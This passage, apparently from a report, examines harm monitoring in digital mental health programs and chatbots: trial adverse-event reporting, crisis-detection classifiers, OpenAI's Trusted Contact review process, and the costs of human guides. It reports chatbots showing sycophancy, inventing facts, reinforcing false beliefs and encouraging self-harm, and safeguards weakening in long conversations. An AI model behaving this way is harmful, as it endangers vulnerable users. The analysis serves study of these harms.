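Simon and colleagues could detect the increase because they had planned to count self-harm in every group, using records that did not depend on questionnaire responses. Few studies of self-guided programs do anything comparable. In *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (2026), Munir, Dallison and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of programs for young people, published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported results. Only four did both, and three of those tested versions of the same app, Spark. The largest study, with 10,366 children and teenagers, did neither.

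Three studies implied that no harm had occurred but did not explain how they had looked for it. Some teams may have monitored participants without saying so, but readers cannot tell whether a program was safe or nobody checked for harm.

How studies look for harm also matters. Ten studies used symptom or wellbeing scales to look for adverse events, five asked about suicidal thoughts or other risks, and two relied on participants to come forward if they felt distressed. A scale can miss harm that is easy to understand when someone describes it. For example, in a study of the app Whitu, one exercise asked users to name three people who supported them, and a user who could not do so felt worse.

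Trials registered in advance are not much better at reporting harm. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined 23 completed trials. Six reported adverse events in their main results, seven reported that there were none, and two described adverse events as "not applicable". Some trials that reported no events listed reasons for dropping out that could have been adverse events.

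Human support affects what researchers notice. Trials with in-person support mentioned adverse events more often than those with remote support or none (82% against 50%), though they did not report more of them. This could distort a comparison between guided and self-guided programs:

recorded rate = true rate × share of events that researchers notice

A guided program can appear more harmful than a self-guided one because its staff learn of more cases. If 4% of users come to harm in each program, but the guides learn of three-quarters of their cases and the self-guided program's researchers learn of a quarter of theirs, the recorded rates will be 3% and 1%. Symptom questionnaires largely avoid this problem because both groups fill them in, but they miss harm among users who don't answer.

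### Harm from generative chatbots

A generative chatbot can cause harm in ways that fixed lessons cannot. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, drew 22 types of risk and harm from 32 articles. They sorted them into five overlapping groups:

- psychological harm, such as worsening suicidal thoughts, psychosis or emotional dependence;
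- harm to behaviour and relationships, including children's social development;
- harm to thinking and learning, such as relying on the chatbot too much;
- unsafe replies, including invented facts and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says;
- problems with privacy, marketing and oversight.

All 32 articles were conceptual, so they identify what could go wrong but not how often it does.

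The best evidence that some of these harms occur comes from patient records. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a study in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* that searched thousands of them. It found cases, recorded by clinicians during treatment, in which conversations with chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened an eating disorder. The records do not establish the cause with certainty. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and the chatbot may then make it worse. Records also miss people whose clinicians never asked about chatbots and people who were not in treatment.

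News reports are further removed from the patient. *Generative AI and mental health* (ICT&Health, 2026) describes a review of media coverage that found 71 articles about 36 cases. That is about two articles per case, so counting articles overstates the number of people involved. Journalists also have more reason to report a death than less severe harm, so the cases are a poor sample of chatbot harm in general.

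Lawsuits contain allegations that a court has yet to test. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes a family suing Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, over a teenager's suicide. Lawyers may obtain full transcripts that no researcher has seen, so such cases could eventually produce strong evidence about individual deaths, but a settlement would leave the question of cause unanswered.

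The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes a panel whose speakers agreed that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much. The speakers also said that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly to signs of distress and share reliable sources of help. Records of harm leave out the people helped by such replies, so they cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

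### How many people a trial needs

Researchers sometimes treat a trial without serious events as proof of safety. If the true risk for each user is p, the chance of seeing no events among n users is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. A trial with 100 users and no serious events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palmer and colleagues' ieso study had no serious adverse events among 299 people, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1%. In a service with a million users, a 1% rate would mean serious adverse events for 10,000 people.

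Showing that a program causes a rare harm takes many more people, because researchers have to compare two small rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 23,500 people per group to detect that a chatbot had doubled the rate of a serious event from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is more people than Simon and colleagues' entire trial included. In the Therabot trial, 106 people used the chatbot.

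Even rarer harms can matter when a product has enough users. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 100,000 of them were seriously harmed as a result, that would be 2,300 people a week. A trial with 23,500 users would probably not include any cases.

For harms this rare, researchers depend on reports from products already in use. Britain's medicines regulator collects such reports through its Yellow Card scheme, which covers digital treatments as well as drugs. But 83% of the digital mental health experts whom Taher and colleagues consulted agreed that they had not known this. These reports can reveal an unexpected type of harm, but they cannot show how common it is unless the regulator also knows how many people used the product and what share of the harms was reported.

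### Whether guides prevent harm

Trials have not shown that adding a guide prevents harm, but a trial of feasible size could show that it prevents deterioration. If 5.8% of people deteriorated without a guide and 3.4% with one, researchers would need about 1,200 people per group to detect the difference. The Appalachian trial planned roughly 1,120 per group, so it could come close to being able to detect such a difference if enough participants complete its questionnaires.

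Self-harm is harder to study in the people most trials admit, because they harm themselves less often. If a guide halved a rate of 0.2%, researchers would again need about 23,500 people per group to detect the difference. They would need only about 1,500 per group in a population like Simon and colleagues', where about 3% of people harmed themselves within 18 months. Trials usually exclude such high-risk people for their own safety, but including them would make it easier to find out whether guides reduce self-harm.

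Such a trial would randomly assign people to the same program with or without a guide, give everyone the same emergency cover, and use medical records to count self-harm in both groups. It would define the guide's job in advance, since a guide who encourages practice may have a different effect from one who asks about suicidal thoughts every week.

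## Detecting danger and passing it to a person

To prevent harm, a service has to notice that a user is in danger and get someone to act in time. This takes several steps, and the service can lose the user at any of them:

share of people in danger who get help = share who show a sign × share of signs detected × share of true alerts that reviewers act on × share of people reached in time

Suppose 80% of people in danger show some sign, software detects 90% of those signs, reviewers act on 90% of the true alerts, and staff reach 70% of those people in time. Only about 45% of the people in danger would get help in time, although no single step looks especially bad. If a company advertises 90% detection, that figure covers only the second of these four steps.

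### A five-point rise at a Canadian clinic

The online clinic at the University of Regina, where Hadjistavropoulos and her team ran their trials, relies mainly on questionnaires to detect danger. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every week. According to *Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource*, a therapist phones if either score rises by five points or more, or if the patient's answers suggest a raised risk of suicide. Patients on weekly support also get a call if they write something worrying or have not logged in for a week. Peynenburg and colleagues report that patients in the clinic's trial of one or two emails a week could ask for a call.

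A five-point threshold is fairly sensitive, since it is one point below the rise that would count as deterioration for Ines. Under the same assumptions about measurement error, about 5% of patients whose depression had not changed would score at least five points higher on a second questionnaire. If therapists compared each score with the previous week's, a clinic with 100 patients might make five unnecessary calls a week. That seems acceptable when the caller already knows the patient.

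The rule misses worsening in patients who start at 23 or above on the PHQ-9, because the scale stops at 27 and their scores cannot rise by five points. For these patients, the clinic depends on the suicide question, the GAD-7 and anything they write. On the weekly schedule, someone who becomes suicidal the day after a therapist reviews her questionnaires and messages may wait several days for a call.

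Once a therapist notices a problem, the clinic is well placed to respond because it accepts only residents of Saskatchewan and requires each to name a medical contact for emergencies. Similarly, in the ieso study, concerns raised by a score or call went to a clinician who had the patient's details, whereas a chatbot company may have only a user's email address.

### Software that scans messages

Questionnaires arrive on a schedule, but people in a crisis often write to whoever is available. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find such messages quickly. The researchers worked with Cerebral, an American online mental health company. Its patients send their care teams thousands of messages a day, mostly about things like appointments and medication.

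The system first filtered out any message that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". This removed about 90% of messages. A statistical model then used the wording of each remaining message to estimate the probability that it showed suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence.

The team had to decide how high that probability should be before the software raised an alert. They asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and after discussion settled on 20. If p is the probability of a crisis, an alert is then worthwhile when:

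20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.8%

The model's estimates were not accurate enough to use this figure directly, and the threshold that worked best in practice was 1%.

Every ten minutes, the software posted new alerts to a group of crisis specialists, each with the text of the message and a link to the patient's medical record. A specialist read each alert, recorded whether it was appropriate, and dealt with the case. Staff still read the other messages in the usual way, so the software mainly changed which messages they saw first.

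In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, just over 500 of them crises. The model detected 97.5% of the crises that reached it, and 66% of its alerts were correct. That works out at about 25 alerts a day, eight or nine of them false. Before the system was introduced, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to a message. With it, specialists assessed alerts in a median time of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that delay came from the ten-minute schedule, since specialists usually dealt with an alert within a minute after it appeared.

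The reported detection rate may be too high, because researchers learned of a missed crisis only if other staff noticed it, and they counted every other unflagged message as safe. The paper also gives two figures, four and 28, for the number of crises the filter missed. If 28 is correct, the two stages together caught about 93% of crises. The filter missed phrases such as "tired of being alive".

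The system did worse on a harder test, built partly from messages that patients had sent in the week before a recorded crisis. It flagged 88% of the messages that were not themselves crises. It could easily tell a suicidal message from a thank-you note, but not from a message by someone who was struggling but not suicidal. Most people who use a therapy chatbot write about their distress, so a similar classifier would probably raise many more false alarms on a chatbot than it did at Cerebral.

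Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether faster assessment led to fewer injuries or hospital admissions. Newer language models should make better classifiers because they can interpret a whole conversation instead of matching phrases. But a service that uses them would still need specialists ready to respond to alerts, as Cerebral had.

### What happens in ChatGPT

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

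By August 2025, OpenAI staff were reviewing conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt other people, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT instead gave suicidal users the number of a crisis line.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts this at more than a million people a week. The number of people in danger may differ, because some people who write such things are in no immediate danger and some who are in danger never write them. OpenAI also warns that because these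 conversations are so rare, small changes in the method can alter the estimate considerably.

Since May 2026, a person can be told. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature through which an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. An alert then goes through these steps:

- Automatic monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
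- ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
- A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. The company aims to do this in under an hour.
- If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

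In this procedure, the reviewer can alert a friend but does not phone the user or send help. The friend may be asleep, and has to judge the danger without knowing what the user wrote. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature "is not an emergency service". The sample message includes an instruction to call local emergency services if the contact is worried about immediate safety. An adult who has not named a contact receives only crisis numbers and encouragement to seek help.

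Few users may know that they can name someone. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing in the set-up mentioned the feature, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first replied that it could not find such a feature. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. When NPR asked how many people had enrolled, an OpenAI spokesperson said adoption was "good" but gave no number.

A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive alerts about the teenager's acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this protection had not worked. In the same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas of the group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

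OpenAI has continued to make referrals to the police. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The announcement concerned violence, so it does not show how often anyone sought emergency help for a suicidal user.

### The workload for a million users

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when danger is rare. Imagine a chatbot with a million users a week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are in danger. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people in danger, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. If it flags each person at most once a week:

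true alerts = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false alerts = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Only one alert in eight is true, and the classifier misses 150 people. Reviewers need about 945 hours a week to read the alerts at five minutes each. If each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, the company needs 32 reviewers.

The company could improve the classifier, or make it more cautious by lowering the threshold for an alert. The last two columns show what each might do:

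| | Original classifier | Better classifier (specificity 99.9%) | Lower threshold (sensitivity 95%, specificity 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,425 |
| False alerts | 9,985 | 999 | 29,955 |
| People in danger missed | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12% | 57% | 5% |
| Hours of review | 945 | 196 | 2,615 |

Raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% cuts the work by almost four-fifths. Lowering the threshold finds 75 more people but takes reviewers about 1,670 extra hours, or 22 hours for each additional person. It also adds 266 false alarms for each additional person, far more than the 20 that Cerebral's team would accept. Whether 22 hours is too much depends on what else the reviewers could do with that time and whether finding someone helps that person.

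A million people would be 0.15% of about 670 million users. With the original classifier, a service of that size would need over 20,000 reviewers, far more than a small team. OpenAI must therefore review only a narrow set of conversations, such as those of users who have named a contact, or use a far more specific classifier. Even so, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content.

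### Danger that builds over many messages

Ines might write on Monday that she isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that she has given away her cat, and on Friday that her family would manage without her. A classifier that scores each message separately might not flag any of them.

A simple calculation shows how much it might lose. Suppose the initial risk is 0.15% and each worrying remark is three times as common among people in danger as among others. One remark raises the risk to about 0.45%, well below the 4.8% at which an alert would be worthwhile under Cerebral's 20-to-1 rule. If the remarks are independent, four of them multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, and the risk reaches 11%. The true figure would be lower because the remarks overlap: someone who sleeps badly is also more likely to feel like a burden. A reviewer would still learn much more from the four together than from any one of them.

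Long conversations can also weaken the chatbot's own safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifier that blocks unsafe content had also sometimes rated it as less serious than it was.

OpenAI responded by adding "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. In tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The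 tests also did not measure whether a reviewer received an alert.

These notes can be wrong. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make a harmless request look suspicious in a later conversation. Keeping even a short, temporary record of someone's worst moments also reduces their privacy.

### When people know that someone may read

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts she had kept from her therapist, parents and best friend, and who later died by suicide. Her case is a strong argument for monitoring, since her messages could have led someone to help her. But she may have written so openly only because she thought no person would find out. If so, she would also have kept these thoughts from a chatbot she knew was monitored.

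One case cannot show how common this is. If monitoring made a third of people in danger hide it, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would detect only 60% of all people in danger, and its published sensitivity would not change. ChatGPT's warning may add to the problem because users see it before a reviewer opens the conversation, so a frightened user can claim to have been joking or switch to another chatbot. But the warning avoids secret surveillance, and it may prompt some people to contact the friend themselves.

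Some people who have been suicidal want this kind of help. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in its focus groups had asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. These participants already belonged to peer support groups, so they were probably more open than most. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone would enrol because a chatbot suggested it. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which makes it hard for them to name a contact.

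Human review also affects the privacy of people who are in no danger. In the worked example, reviewers read the conversations of seven such people for every person correctly flagged. Users may accept this if they trust the reason for it, but companies also read conversations for other purposes. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal details, to improve the company's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's highest court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. Users might disclose more if a company clearly promises that only safety reviewers will read flagged conversations than if it warns generally that "staff" may read them. A company could test this by randomising the wording.

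### Tired reviewers, nights and borders

A reviewer who sees seven false alerts for every true one may start to expect the next to be false. If reviewers wrongly dismissed a fifth of the true alerts, they would miss 270 of the 1,350 people the classifier found, more than the 150 it missed. Cerebral's specialists still responded within a minute and showed no obvious sign of discounting alerts, but only a third of their alerts were false and the researchers followed them for just a month. The work is also hard on people. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes crisis counsellors as scarce and at risk of burnout from tens of thousands of messages a day.

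Services can measure this loss by mixing in old alerts whose outcomes they know and checking how many the reviewers catch late in a shift. They can also have two people judge some of the same cases. At Cerebral, the people who labelled messages agreed on 93% of a random sample. Judging whether a chatbot's reply was good enough is harder, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A false alert usually takes up a few minutes, but a reviewer who has to decide whether to contact someone's family should have time to ask a colleague.

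Users can be in danger at any hour, and use of Therabot rose in the middle of the night. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or almost six people working 30 hours each. A small company might have too few alerts to justify that staffing but still need it, because a true alert at 3 a.m. needs a response that night. Several companies could share a night team, although more strangers would then have access to users' conversations.

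Distance makes it harder to respond. The Regina therapist knows which province her patient lives in and whom to call, but a reviewer in California may not know which country a user is writing from or speak the language. Local care may also be scarce. According to *Between Help and Harm*, nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. A contact the user has chosen partly solves the problem of distance, since a sister in Nairobi knows where he lives and which hospital is open. This doesn't help users who have no one to choose, and they may be at greater risk.

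### A phone number instead of a person

A company can give someone the number of a crisis line at any hour and at almost no cost. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain and a directory of helplines elsewhere. This is reasonable because there is some evidence that crisis lines reduce distress and make suicide attempts less likely. Crisis lines also employ people trained for such conversations, and a software company may not.

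But the user has to make contact, and somebody has to answer. In 2020, the American national lifeline responded to about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, according to figures that Swaminathan and colleagues cite. The service has since become 988, so these figures may no longer apply. If half of the people who saw the number texted it and 56% of those got a reply, 28% would reach someone. Companies could at least report how many people tap the number. They could also connect the user directly and keep the chat open until a counsellor replies.

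Some people will refuse to call the number they are shown and will keep talking to the chatbot. Repeating the number may feel like a rejection. The chatbot might do better to ask what makes calling difficult and offer other options, such as texting or contacting a friend. But if someone is in immediate danger, a service that has promised human cover should not treat displaying a number as keeping that promise.

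### What would show that escalation saves people

Faster reviews and more alerts don't prove that anyone is safer. In Simon and colleagues' trial, care managers watched for suicide risk, yet self-harm did not fall. The care managers worked through appointments scheduled days ahead, so the result does not rule out a benefit from reaching someone within minutes. But given that result, companies should have to show that such rapid contact helps.

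A company that cannot review every alert already leaves some people without a reviewer. It could still send the most urgent alerts to staff, then randomly divide the remaining people with similar risk scores into two equal groups. One group would get a prompt call from a trained person, and the other would get the best automatic response and crisis numbers. Researchers would compare self-harm and deaths in the two groups using medical records. They could not rely on later conversations, because someone who stops writing may have recovered, changed chatbots or died.

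The trial would need about 7,100 people per group if 3% of those without a call harmed themselves within 18 months, as in Simon and colleagues' trial, and a call reduced this by a quarter. Health systems could run it more easily than chatbot companies because they already hold the records and know how to reach their patients. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest studying hospital admissions and emergency visits next.

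OpenAI could test Trusted Contact by inviting a random selection of users to set it up. Not everyone would accept, which would make any effect harder to detect. If the invitation led an extra 10% of people to enrol, and enrolling cut their rate of self-harm from 3% to 2.25%, the rate among everyone invited would fall only to 2.925%. Detecting that difference would take about 800,000 high-risk people in each group. A chatbot with more than a million weekly users who discuss suicide might be large enough, but the company would need users' permission to link their conversations with medical records, and those who agreed might not be typical.

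In the meantime, companies can publish how many people they flag, how soon a reviewer reads each alert, how often someone reaches the user, and how many emergencies they discover only afterwards. These figures would show at which steps between the first sign of danger and the response people are missed. A trial should also compare how openly monitored and unmonitored users write about suicide. If monitored users disclosed less but harmed themselves just as often, the system would receive fewer alerts and might look more successful, even though it was detecting fewer of the people in danger.

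## What human involvement costs

Guides' weekly messages, interviews with applicants and reviewers' checks of alerts all take staff time. Few services have enough of it, so time spent on one user usually leaves less for others.

### Staff time per patient

Guided online treatment takes much less of a therapist's time than face-to-face therapy. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) reviewed 54 studies, a few of which combined online lessons with in-person sessions. Staff spent a mean of 215 minutes on each patient, a figure raised by a few very long treatments. The median was about 146 minutes, and the range was 46 to 1,198. A standard course of face-to-face CBT takes roughly 450 to 900 minutes.

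Therapists spent the most time per patient at a Dutch service that offered online modules alongside in-person sessions. They had no clear instructions and added the modules to their usual sessions instead of replacing any, so each patient took more time than in ordinary face-to-face treatment.

Most of these figures leave out a large part of the work. In 48 of the 54 studies, researchers counted only direct work for a patient, such as messages, calls and checking exercises. *Internet-versus group-administered cognitive behaviour therapy for panic disorder in a psychiatric setting* reports 35 minutes per patient, but that covers only the time therapists spent answering emails.

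Brunner and colleagues asked nine therapists at an online clinic in Bergen, Norway, to record their work on 95 patients during a typical week. The therapists spent 55 minutes on each patient. They spent about 15 of those minutes reading patients' exercises and writing messages on the treatment platform, and the other 40 (73.7% of the total) on work outside it. Six therapists later recorded this outside work in more detail. Diagnostic interviews and medical records each took about 30% of that time, and the rest went on meetings and exchanging information with colleagues and other services.

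Over a 12-week course, 55 minutes a week comes to 659 minutes, which is well within the range for face-to-face CBT sessions alone. Face-to-face therapists also keep records and go to meetings, so it is fairer to compare the 15 minutes on the platform with a weekly session of 45 to 60 minutes. Online treatment does save time by this measure, but only in the work that replaces the session. The Bergen figures come from one small clinic and exclude time spent on applicants who never started treatment.

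### How costs grow with the number of users

Guidance and screening take time for every user, so twice as many users need twice as many hours. Screening can take more time than guidance, as in the ieso study, where the first assessment took most of the 1.6 clinician hours per participant. Reading alerts also takes longer with more users, but a better classifier can reduce the hours per user. Other work takes largely the same time however many users there are. For example, a company needs about the same number of transcripts to estimate its chatbot's error rate whether it has ten thousand users or a million. Training and supervision fall in between, because they increase whenever the service hires more guides.

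staff hours = users × hours per user + alerts × hours per alert + fixed hours

Suppose every user takes an eight-week program. A guide spends 146 minutes on each of them, alerts arrive at the same rate as in the earlier example of a million users, and someone is on duty day and night:

| Staff hours over eight weeks | 100 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly guidance | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
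| Reading alerts | 1 | 76 | 7,560 |
| One person always on duty | 1,344 | 1,344 | 1,344 |

In the two smaller services, the person on duty has plenty of time to read the alerts. With 100 users, round-the-clock cover takes more than five times as many hours as guidance. With a million users, guidance takes about 320 times as many hours as reading alerts. These differences in hours may help explain why small clinics employ guides but close at night, while large chatbot companies employ reviewers but no guides.

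Fixed costs can exceed the cost of the guides even in an ordinary health service. Khan, Heggelund and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Outcomes of a Therapist-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, studied one guided program at four Norwegian hospitals. The program cost an average of $1,030 per patient, with $235 going to therapists and $795 to the platform, training and local management. When patient numbers at one hospital fell by half in a year, its fixed cost per patient rose from $1,415 to $2,893, while its therapist cost hardly changed.

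On these figures, a hospital that removed its guides would save less than a quarter of the cost of treatment. The true saving is probably larger, because Khan and colleagues based the therapist cost on patient contact and may have missed much of the work that the Bergen therapists recorded. Even so, a service with half its places unfilled can waste more money than it spends on guides.

### Staff hours for one extra responder

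In the 2026 network meta-analysis, therapeutic support produced about 4.3 more responders per 100 users than automated support, using the earlier conversion from g. Guiding 100 people at the median of 146 minutes takes 243 hours:

243 hours ÷ 4.3 extra responders ≈ 57 hours per extra responder

A therapist could use those 57 hours to give four to eight people a full course of face-to-face CBT.

The estimate depends heavily on a difference between support levels that was not statistically significant. The trials do not rule out a true difference of zero, or one twice as large as estimated (a g of 0.24 instead of 0.12). If the difference is zero, the 243 hours produce no extra responders. If it is twice as large, they produce 8.7, at 28 hours each.

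The result also depends on the estimate of staff time. At the mean of 215 minutes, one extra responder would take 84 hours. The Bergen therapists' full 659 minutes would give a much higher figure, but the calculation should include only the hours that the guide adds, and a service without guides might still interview its patients and keep records on them.

The guide time needed for each extra responder also depends on who gets a guide. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, guided programs had seven more responders per 100 people than self-guided ones among those with moderate depression, and 15 more among those with moderately severe depression. At 146 minutes of guide time per person, each extra responder takes about 35 hours in the first group and 16 in the second. These are rough estimates from largely separate trials, but they suggest that a service could at least halve the guide time per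 extra responder by giving guides to people with moderately severe rather than moderate depression.

### Cost per year of healthy life

Economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to judge whether money is better spent on a guide or on, say, a hip operation. Hours per responder cannot show this. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health.

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

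Whether human involvement is good value depends on what people would otherwise receive (the comparator) and whose costs count (the perspective). A health service's perspective includes therapists' wages, while a societal perspective also includes costs such as lost work. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) generally considers a treatment good value if it costs less than £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

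In *Cost-utility analysis of integrated therapist and online CBT*, Li, Parrott and colleagues (2026) evaluated a treatment with much more human contact than most iCBT. They randomised 451 people with depression in England to usual care alone or usual care plus CBT. Therapists delivered the CBT mostly by live text chat, with online worksheets and videos. The therapy group averaged a little over six hours of sessions per person.

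The therapy group cost health and social services £1,009 more per person and gained an extra 0.033 QALYs, or about 12 days in full health. That is £30,576 per QALY, close to the middle of NICE's range. From a societal perspective it was £38,152. Both figures are uncertain because the interval for the health gain just included zero. The researchers estimated a 26% chance that the treatment was good value for the health service at the lower threshold and a 50% chance at the higher one. They advise against adopting it as a standalone option unless longer studies show that it is worth the cost.

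Training and supervision cost £487 per participant, more than the £412 for the sessions. If Li and colleagues had left out these costs, they would have reported about £16,000 per QALY, and the treatment would have looked like very good value. The trial spread the cost of training nine therapists over only 225 patients, and a permanent service could spread it over many more. But even if training were free, the treatment would cost about £26,000 per QALY.

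Trials that compare different amounts of support are more useful for deciding how much to buy. Guliani, Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of varying degrees and models*, analysed a 673-patient trial from the Regina clinic. Specialist therapists spent 109 minutes per patient on weekly support, or 155 minutes if they also answered emails within one working day. In a third group, therapists at community clinics, whose work was mainly face to face, spent 136 minutes per patient on weekly support.

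Over a year, patients had 0.73 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) with weekly specialist support, 0.71 with the faster replies and 0.72 with community therapists. From a societal perspective, the faster replies cost more than community support and produced slightly fewer QALYs. Weekly specialist support cost 42,328 Canadian dollars per additional QALY compared with community support, under the $50,000 limit that Guliani and colleagues used.

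However, the specialist option had only a 38% chance of being the best value of the three, compared with 33% for one picked at random. The 46 extra minutes for faster replies cost about $54 per patient. Average total costs differed between the groups by up to $358, mostly because of other health care and lost work, so random variation in those costs could easily hide the effect of a guide's time.

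The evidence for phone calls is more favourable. *Telephone-supported computerised cognitive-behavioural therapy* (Gilbody, Brabyn and colleagues, 2017) compared telephone support with minimal support for 369 people with depression using the online program MoodGYM. Depending on the assumptions, the calls either saved money overall or cost less than £30,000 per QALY. According to Guliani and colleagues, Canada's health technology agency also favoured guides in its 2019 assessment, judging guided iCBT better value for major depression than self-guided iCBT, individual CBT or usual care.

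Many other evaluations do not show what a guide is worth because they do not compare different amounts of human support. *Cost Utility Analysis of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depressive Disorder* compares self-guided treatment in China with a waiting list. *Internet-Based Mental Health Intervention for Depressive Symptoms in Young Adults* reports that guided iCBT gave students in Hong Kong more QALYs than in-person CBT at a lower cost, but this result comes from a model with inputs from many separate studies. In one study covered by the review *Cost-effectiveness of digital health interventions for supporting mental health*, guided iCBT was cheaper than in-person CBT but produced fewer QALYs. Guliani and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 33 evaluations in which 81% of online programs were cost-effective, but none compared different amounts of therapist support.

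A program can also be good value and still increase spending. Fierce Healthcare's *Virtual depression and anxiety programs prove effective but costs vary wildly* reports that an American assessment by the Peterson Health Technology Institute found that virtual programs worked, but that the most widely adopted ones were raising costs by $25.6 million a year. An insurer with a fixed budget would have to find that money elsewhere, however much the programs improved patients' health.

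Session costs in Li and colleagues' trial imply about £63 per hour of a therapist's time, so the 57 hours given earlier for each extra responder would cost roughly £3,600. To meet NICE's thresholds, that responder would have to gain between 0.10 and 0.14 QALYs. If responding to treatment raises someone's quality of life by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the benefit would have to last six to nine months. Since the guide's average advantage has mostly gone by six months, giving everyone a therapist as a guide looks like borderline value at best. This calculation leaves out the benefit to people who improve without counting as responders, and the cost of training and supervision.

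### Better care for a few or some care for many

Most economic evaluations estimate what more support would add for people already in treatment. A service with a waiting list also has to consider the people it hasn't reached. If 2,000 people with depression apply to a service that has 1,000 staff hours, it could give 411 of them 146 minutes each with a guide, or call all 2,000 for half an hour each.

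It could also use stepped care, in which everyone starts with little help and those who do not improve get more. The table uses the network's estimates, under which automated support produces 9.4 more responders per 100 than usual care and therapeutic support 13.7 more:

| Use of 1,000 staff hours | Who gets the program | Extra responders compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly guidance for 411 people | Only those 411 | 56 |
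| Weekly guidance for 411 people | All 2,000, most with automated support | 206 |
| One early call for everyone | All 2,000, with automated support | 188, plus any benefit of the call |
| Stepped care, with a guide for 411 people who are not improving | All 2,000, most with automated support | Up to 213 |

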